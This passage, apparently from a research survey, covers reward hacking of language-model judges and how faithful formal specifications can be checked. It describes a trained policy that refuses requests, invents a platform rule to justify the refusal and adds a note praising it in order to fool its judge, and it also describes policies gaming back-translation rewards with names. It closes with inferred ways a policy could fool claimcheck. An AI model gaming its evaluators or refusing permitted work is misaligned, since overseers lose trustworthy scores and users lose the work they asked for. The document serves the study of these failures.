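Wang's judges answered without reasoning first. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges that reason first are harder to exploit, using general requests such as writing an essay. Their gold standard was a large reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b. They trained smaller judges to imitate its scores from 0 to 9, and then trained policies against those judges.

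Policies trained against non-reasoning judges, even one with 14 billion parameters, eventually got nearly perfect scores from those judges while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Policies trained against reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters scored well with both those judges and gpt-oss-120b, so reasoning seemed to have solved the problem.

A Llama 3.1 8B policy learned to refuse the request, invent a platform rule that prohibited it, mark the end of its response, and add a note praising the refusal. It did this in all 100 examples that the researchers inspected. The trick still fooled gpt-oss-120b after the researchers rewrote the judge's prompt to warn about it.

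The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in training. On the creative-writing half of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 scored the policy at 89.6% and Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. So the policies that scored highest under the gold standard had learned to deceive it. From the scores alone, Liu and colleagues would have reached the opposite conclusion about reasoning judges.

The smaller judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and may have picked up its weaknesses too. Policies trained against reasoning judges that had not learned from it showed ordinary judge hacking, with high scores from the training judge and low ones from gpt-oss-120b. ReForm's main evaluation judge had also supplied training examples, so it could have passed on its weaknesses in the same way.

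The policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, probably because the policies had found a strategy that worked. Short runs wouldn't have revealed the trick, and training in ReForm lasted only 400 steps.

### Applying exposure to specifications

No study has measured exposure for formal specifications, so this part is inference. The frequency of a fault probably matters as much as how well it fools the judge, and weak specifications are common. In Verus-SpecGym, about 19% of GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications accepted everything they should but also something they shouldn't. If we combine this with the judge's 26% false-positive rate on faulty specifications of all kinds, the exposure in a step of 256 answers is

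256 × 0.19 × 0.26 ≈ 13.

This assumes that the policy can always prove its code against a weak specification. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, policies exploited patterns with exposures as low as 1.92. An exposure of 13 is well above that, although 1.92 comes from a different task and a much smaller model, so it isn't a threshold for specifications.

Deliberately deceptive comments may be rare, although nobody seems to have counted them. Even if a judge accepted every specification with such a comment, the policy would have to write one in about 0.75% of its answers to reach an exposure of 1.92. But models use descriptive names by default, so weak bodies with accurate-sounding names could be about as common as weak bodies. A policy would therefore probably learn to leave out clauses before it learned to write false comments.

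Whether training favors a weak specification depends on the other answers in its group. If the reward doesn't require a proof, as in FormaRL, a specification that the judge accepts 26% of the time will usually score below average when most of the others are faithful. But if the reward requires a proof and the policy can rarely prove its code against a faithful specification, a weak one that the judge accepts will often be the only success among eight answers, with an advantage of about 2.6. In this respect, difficult verification tasks resemble the hard problems on which Lyu and colleagues saw all the exploitation.

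False comments could still appear later in training. Once most answers in a group contain the same weak contract, the average reward is close to what that contract earns. If the policy still occasionally added a reassuring comment, and the judge accepted those versions more often, training would then favor them. This would resemble how "Thought process:" replaced "{".

A developer could estimate these exposures before training by sampling specifications from the starting policy, sorting them by fault, and recording how often the judge accepts each kind. Lyu and colleagues needed only 4,000 samples for each set of problems. Any pattern missing from all 4,000 had an exposure of at most 0.19, too low for early exploitation in their experiments. They could recognise their patterns with simple text rules, but a developer would need tests or a reference specification for each sampled problem to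 recognise a missing clause.

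## claimcheck: reading the specification without seeing the requirement

How often a policy is rewarded for a fault depends partly on how often the judge accepts it, so changing how the judge works could also help. Most of the judges described so far read the requirement and the specification in the same prompt. A model that has just read "sort a list" will probably treat the specification as describing sorting, even if a clause is missing, and telling it not to may not work.

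claimcheck, which Amster and colleagues described in October 2026, keeps the two texts apart. One model, the informalizer, receives only the specification and describes in plain English what it guarantees. Another model, the judge, receives the requirement and this description, and decides whether they express the same guarantee. The judge never sees the specification.

One of the test contracts is for a method called `remove_front`, which should drop the front element of an array `a` and return the rest as an array `c`. The contract assumes that `a` isn't empty, and its postcondition is:

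```
ensures a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]
```

A Dafny slice includes its start but not its end, so this one contains everything except the last element. For [1, 2, 3] the contract requires [1, 2], but the user wanted [2, 3]. The correct slice would be `a[1..]`.

The informalizer, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote that `c` contains every element of `a` except the last. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared this with the requirement and rejected the contract for removing the wrong element. The contract's name, `remove_front`, describes the right behaviour but didn't mislead the informalizer in this case.

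### A benchmark with harmless edits

Amster and colleagues tested claimcheck on 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a specification. The Dafny pairs come from textbook programs. The others come from university competition problems with theorem statements in the proof assistants Lean, Isabelle and Rocq.

| Language | Faithful originals | Harmless rewrites | Unfaithful pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
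| Dafny | 62 | 118 | 182 | 362 |
| Lean | 293 | 338 | 665 | 1,296 |
| Isabelle | 285 | 325 | 310 | 920 |
| Rocq | 185 | 248 | 223 | 656 |

The unfaithful pairs come from deliberate damage to one of the two texts. If the test contained only these and the originals, a judge could get a perfect score by spotting which specifications looked edited. The harmless rewrites prevent this, because they change the text of a specification but not its meaning. For example, a rewrite might merge two `ensures` clauses into one or add "and true" to a theorem. Dafny and Lean proved each of their rewrites equivalent to the original, while the Isabelle and Rocq rewrites follow general rules of logic.

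Some of the unfaithful statements are harder to notice than others. In Isabelle, 92% of them simply negate the original, as do 83% in Rocq, and this is easy to notice. About half of the unfaithful Lean statements have a changed number or a tightened or loosened inequality.

### How much the separation helps

The benchmark's main score is macro recall, the average of the percentage of faithful pairs that the judge accepts and the percentage of unfaithful pairs that it rejects. A judge that accepts everything scores 50. The simplest baseline is a single call to Claude Sonnet 4.6 with both texts. A stronger baseline is the fairer comparison because it also includes the list of harmless rewrites and common faults that claimcheck's judge receives.

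| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| Single call with the list | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck, judge also sees the specification | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

claimcheck scored 8.2 to 9.8 points above the simple baseline and 4.2 to 6.0 above the stronger one. When the researchers removed the English description from the version whose judge also sees the specification, macro recall fell by 2.8 to 6.0 points. Leaving some of the harmless rewrites off the list changed it by at most 0.8 points, so the list wasn't simply giving away the answers.

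Another experiment tested whether hiding the requirement matters by showing it to the informalizer. The share of unfaithful pairs that claimcheck rejected fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points, while the share of faithful pairs it accepted stayed the same or rose. Apparently, an informalizer that has seen the requirement is more likely to describe what the specification should guarantee instead of what it does guarantee.

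The benefit also depends on the judge. In a comparison of different judges, each one saw the specification as well as the description:

| Judge | Single call with the list | Gain from adding the description |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning off | 54.3 to 80.3 | +1.0 to +27.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.7 to 84.0 | +3.6 to +13.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.0 to 88.9 | +0.5 to +2.8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 92.2 to 95.6 | −0.4 to +0.9 |

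The description made almost no difference for Gemini, the strongest judge. Gemini's single call with the list also beat the full claimcheck with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on all four languages. A developer who can use a stronger judge may therefore gain more from using it than from adding an informalizer.

### Why a higher score can make a worse reward

Most of claimcheck's gain comes from accepting more faithful specifications. Compared with the stronger baseline, it wrongly accepted fewer of the unfaithful Dafny pairs (5.5%, down from 7.7%) but nearly three times as many of the unfaithful Lean statements (11.6%, up from 4.1%).

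If the reward requires both a proof and the judge's acceptance, the break-even chance of proof is again the rate at which the judge accepts unfaithful specifications divided by the rate at which it accepts faithful ones.

| Judge | Faithful accepted | Unfaithful accepted | Break-even chance of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean, single call with the list | 70.5% | 4.1% | 6% |
| Lean, claimcheck | 87.4% | 11.6% | 13% |
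| Dafny, single call with the list | 85.6% | 7.7% | 9% |
| Dafny, claimcheck | 91.7% | 5.5% | 6% |

By this measure, claimcheck is the better reward for Dafny and the worse one for Lean, although its macro recall is higher on both. Also showing the judge the Lean statement would recover part of the loss. This lowers macro recall, but the judge then rejects about 92% to 94% of unfaithful statements, and the break-even point is 8% to 10%.

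The paper doesn't say which Lean faults claimcheck missed. Small changes to numbers and inequalities are the most likely, because an English description can blur them. A few of the missed statements may have been wrongly labelled as faulty, since nobody proved that every such change altered the meaning.

All these rates come from planted faults in short specifications. Since Qwen2.5-7B caught far fewer of a formalizer's own mistakes than of planted ones, claimcheck would probably also miss more of a policy's mistakes than this benchmark suggests.

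### Lean Workbook and Clover

The idea of translating a specification back into English predates claimcheck. Amster and colleagues trace it to a 2022 project in which the model Codex translated Isabelle into English much more reliably than English into Isabelle. Its researchers proposed using these translations as training data.

Lean Workbook, a dataset from 2024, used back-translation as a filter. Its developers collected contest problems from an online forum and translated them into Lean with a formalizer they had trained. A model then translated each statement back into English, and another call checked whether the result was the same problem as the original. Peng and colleagues checked a sample and found that some errors had still passed the filter. Huang and colleagues adapted this filter for FormaRL's reward, but their judge reads the Lean statement itself. *FMC* (2025) also back-translates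 Lean statements of competition problems, then gives the formalizer a list of the errors found so that it can try again.

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) describes a set of consistency checks for Dafny programs. In one check, GPT-4 wrote a new docstring from the contract without seeing the original docstring, and a separate call compared the two. In another, GPT-4 wrote a new contract from the docstring, and Dafny tried to prove it equivalent to the original.

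| What was damaged | New docstring: rejected in one attempt | New docstring: rejected in all ten attempts | New contract: rejected in one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The docstring | 70% | 57% | 95% |
| The contract | 40% or 60% | 22% | 100% |
| The contract and the program | 70% | 45% | 100% |

The paper reports one result as both 24 out of 60 and 60%. Amster and colleagues read it as 40%, but a table in the paper's appendix supports 60%.

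The docstring check accepted all 60 faithful examples, but Sun and colleagues report that GPT-4 often failed to notice added or missing information unless the two docstrings directly contradicted each other. This is a serious flaw in a faithfulness judge because a weak contract usually leaves out part of the requirement without contradicting it.

Allowing ten attempts and accepting any success made the check weaker still. If the attempts had been independent, fewer than 1% of the damaged contracts would have failed all ten, but 22% did. GPT-4 therefore seems to catch some faults consistently and others only by chance. A pipeline that retries until the check passes will let through the faults it catches only by chance.

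The check with the new contract worked better because Dafny, not a language model, made the comparison. This check accepted only 85% of the faithful examples, mostly because GPT-4 sometimes wrote invalid Dafny. Clover accepts a program only if it passes every check, and no damaged example passed them all.

### Why back-translation lost in Mathesis

*Mathesis* (Yu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) found that back-translation did worse than a direct judge on human-labelled Lean statements of problems from China's university entrance exam. The comparison used DeepSeek-V3 in every role.

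| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | 73% | 100% | 0.85 |
| Back-translation | 93% | 50% | 0.65 |
| LeanScorer | 94% | 89% | 0.92 |

LeanScorer, the team's own method, splits a problem into its conditions and conclusions, rates how well the formal statement expresses each one, and gives a score of zero if any has a major error. F1 combines precision and recall into one number.

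If faithful statements are the positive class in these figures, precision is the share of approvals that were correct, and recall is the share of faithful statements that the method approved. On that reading, the direct judge approved every faithful statement, but 27% of its approvals were wrong. Back-translation rejected half of the faithful statements, but only 7% of its approvals were wrong. The paper's discussion leaves the choice of positive class ambiguous, because it also describes back-translation's low recall as a failure to find inconsistencies.

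On this reading, part of the disagreement with claimcheck comes from the choice of score. F1 gives no direct credit for rejecting unfaithful statements, whereas this counts for half of macro recall. Back-translation would have had higher macro recall than the direct judge if more than about 60% of the test statements were faithful, but Yu and colleagues don't report the share. Back-translation would also have been the safer reward, because its ratio of unfaithful to faithful statements accepted was about a fifth of the direct judge's.

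The direct judges also had opposite weaknesses. DeepSeek-V3 accepted too much, and back-translation made it stricter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected many faithful statements, and claimcheck made it more lenient. The prompts may explain some of this difference, because claimcheck's informalizer has instructions to omit logical structure that doesn't affect the meaning, and its judge has a list of harmless differences. Mathesis also used mistakes that models made naturally. Neither experiment separates these causes, so they don't establish whether back-translation is generally better or worse than a direct judge.

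### Letting a solver decide

A solver can replace the final comparison of English texts. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, tested this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. A model formalizes a rule, translates the formula back into English, and formalizes that English again. The solver Z3 then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, another model call identifies the step that failed, and the model repairs it, up to three times.

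The formulas agreed for 45% to 67% of the rules at first, depending on the model and the area of law. After repairs guided by the best diagnosis method, they agreed for 85% to 95%. A separate language model then compared the original rules with the back-translations and found a substantial difference in meaning for about 16% of the rules whose formulas agreed. This comparison is unreliable, but differences were 1.4 to 2.5 times as common among rules whose formulas disagreed.

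The solver's verdict is exact, but it doesn't establish that the formula matches the rule. Suppose a policy writes a sorting contract that requires only an ordered result. An accurate back-translation is "the result is in order", and formalizing this sentence gives the same weak contract. The two contracts are equivalent, so the check passes. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the check can't detect a condition missing from both formulas.

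Agreement alone would therefore be a poor reward. A policy could earn it with `ensures true`, as long as the back-translation was accurate. Clover's second check avoids this problem because GPT-4 writes the new contract from the requirement itself. If the new contract requires the result to contain the same elements, Dafny can't prove it equivalent to one that omits this condition. But the model writing the new contract may make a mistake, or may interpret an ambiguous requirement differently from the policy.

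*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) still uses a language model as the judge but makes a more detailed comparison. Its system, Monty, checks whether each clause of the requirement appears in the description of the formal assertion, and vice versa. This should help catch omissions if the description is accurate.

### A policy trained against back-translation

*Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning*, a student project by Arsen Shebzukhov, used GRPO to train a policy with a reward based on back-translation. A fixed model translated the policy's Lean statements back into English, and the reward measured how similar the translation was to the original problem.

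Shebzukhov found that the trained policy gave theorems and hypotheses more meaningful names, which helped the back-translator recover the problem. For a problem beginning "Prove that for every nonnegative integer k", the formalizer named its theorem `prove` before this training and scored 0.718. Afterwards it named the theorem `prove_for_every_nonnegative_integer_k` and scored a perfect 1.000, although the rest of the statement was the same.

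In another problem, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are positive integers with a + c ≤ 1982 and a/b + c/d < 1. The task is to prove that 1 − a/b − c/d > 1/1983³. The formalizer declared all four variables as natural numbers, for which Lean's division rounds down. The condition a/b + c/d < 1 then means that both quotients are 0, and the conclusion becomes 1 > 0. The statement was trivial both before and after training, but its score rose from 0.590 to 0.988 with new names for the theorem and its hypotheses, because the back-translator wrote the quotients as ordinary fractions.

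Shebzukhov calls it reward hacking when the back-translator repeats the original problem word for word. Of the studies covered here, this one comes closest to showing a policy that learned to raise its score through names. But the examples are hand-picked, and nobody counted how often this happened. The back-translator was also a small model that sometimes copied Lean code instead of writing English. Part of the gain in both examples came from getting it to write English, which claimcheck's informalizer should do without help.

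Yu and colleagues also trained a formalizer with GRPO, but they rewarded it for statements that compiled and that a direct judge approved. They then trained it to prefer statements that a prover had managed to prove, and this step could favour weak statements that pass the checks. Their prover solved 18.0% of the exam problems from the formalizer's statements and 13.7% from the human-written ones. They suggest that unfaithful statements accepted by LeanScorer may explain part of this difference, along with a style in the human versions that is difficult for provers. They found that LeanScorer sometimes accepted statements whose conclusion was just `True`.

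### How a policy might fool claimcheck

None of these studies trained a policy against claimcheck, so this part is inference. The informalizer isn't given the requirement, but the policy is, and the policy writes the text that the informalizer reads. The policy could therefore restate the requirement in names and comments.

For example, the predicate `IsSortedPermutation` checks length and order but not the elements. If the informalizer relies on the name, it may write that the result is a sorted permutation of the input. The judge would find that this description matches the requirement, and could notice the missing condition only if it also saw the contract.

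The experiment in which the informalizer saw the requirement roughly indicates how much harm names and comments could do by revealing it. On Dafny, it implies that the false-positive rate rose from 5.5% to between 11.5% and 14.3%, and the break-even point from 6% to about 13–15%. A name usually contains only part of the requirement, but a comment can contain all of it. Stripping comments and renaming the policy's own definitions before the informalizer reads them would limit this effect. Sun and colleagues replaced descriptive function names because the names alone could reveal a program's purpose.

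A description that sounds accurate could also hide some faults. The four-clause sorting contract requires the result to contain the same values as the input, but doesn't require the same number of copies of each. An informalizer might reasonably write that the result "contains the same elements in order", which would also describe a correct contract. The description would have to mention repeated elements to preserve the difference, and without the user's requirement in the input, nothing in particular would prompt the informalizer to mention them. Rewarding a policy through claimcheck could therefore make faults like this one more common.

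Back-translation doesn't resolve ambiguous requirements either. For "return the second largest element", an informalizer could correctly report that the contract assumes all elements are different. This makes the assumption easier to notice than in Dafny, but the judge still has to guess whether the user would accept it.
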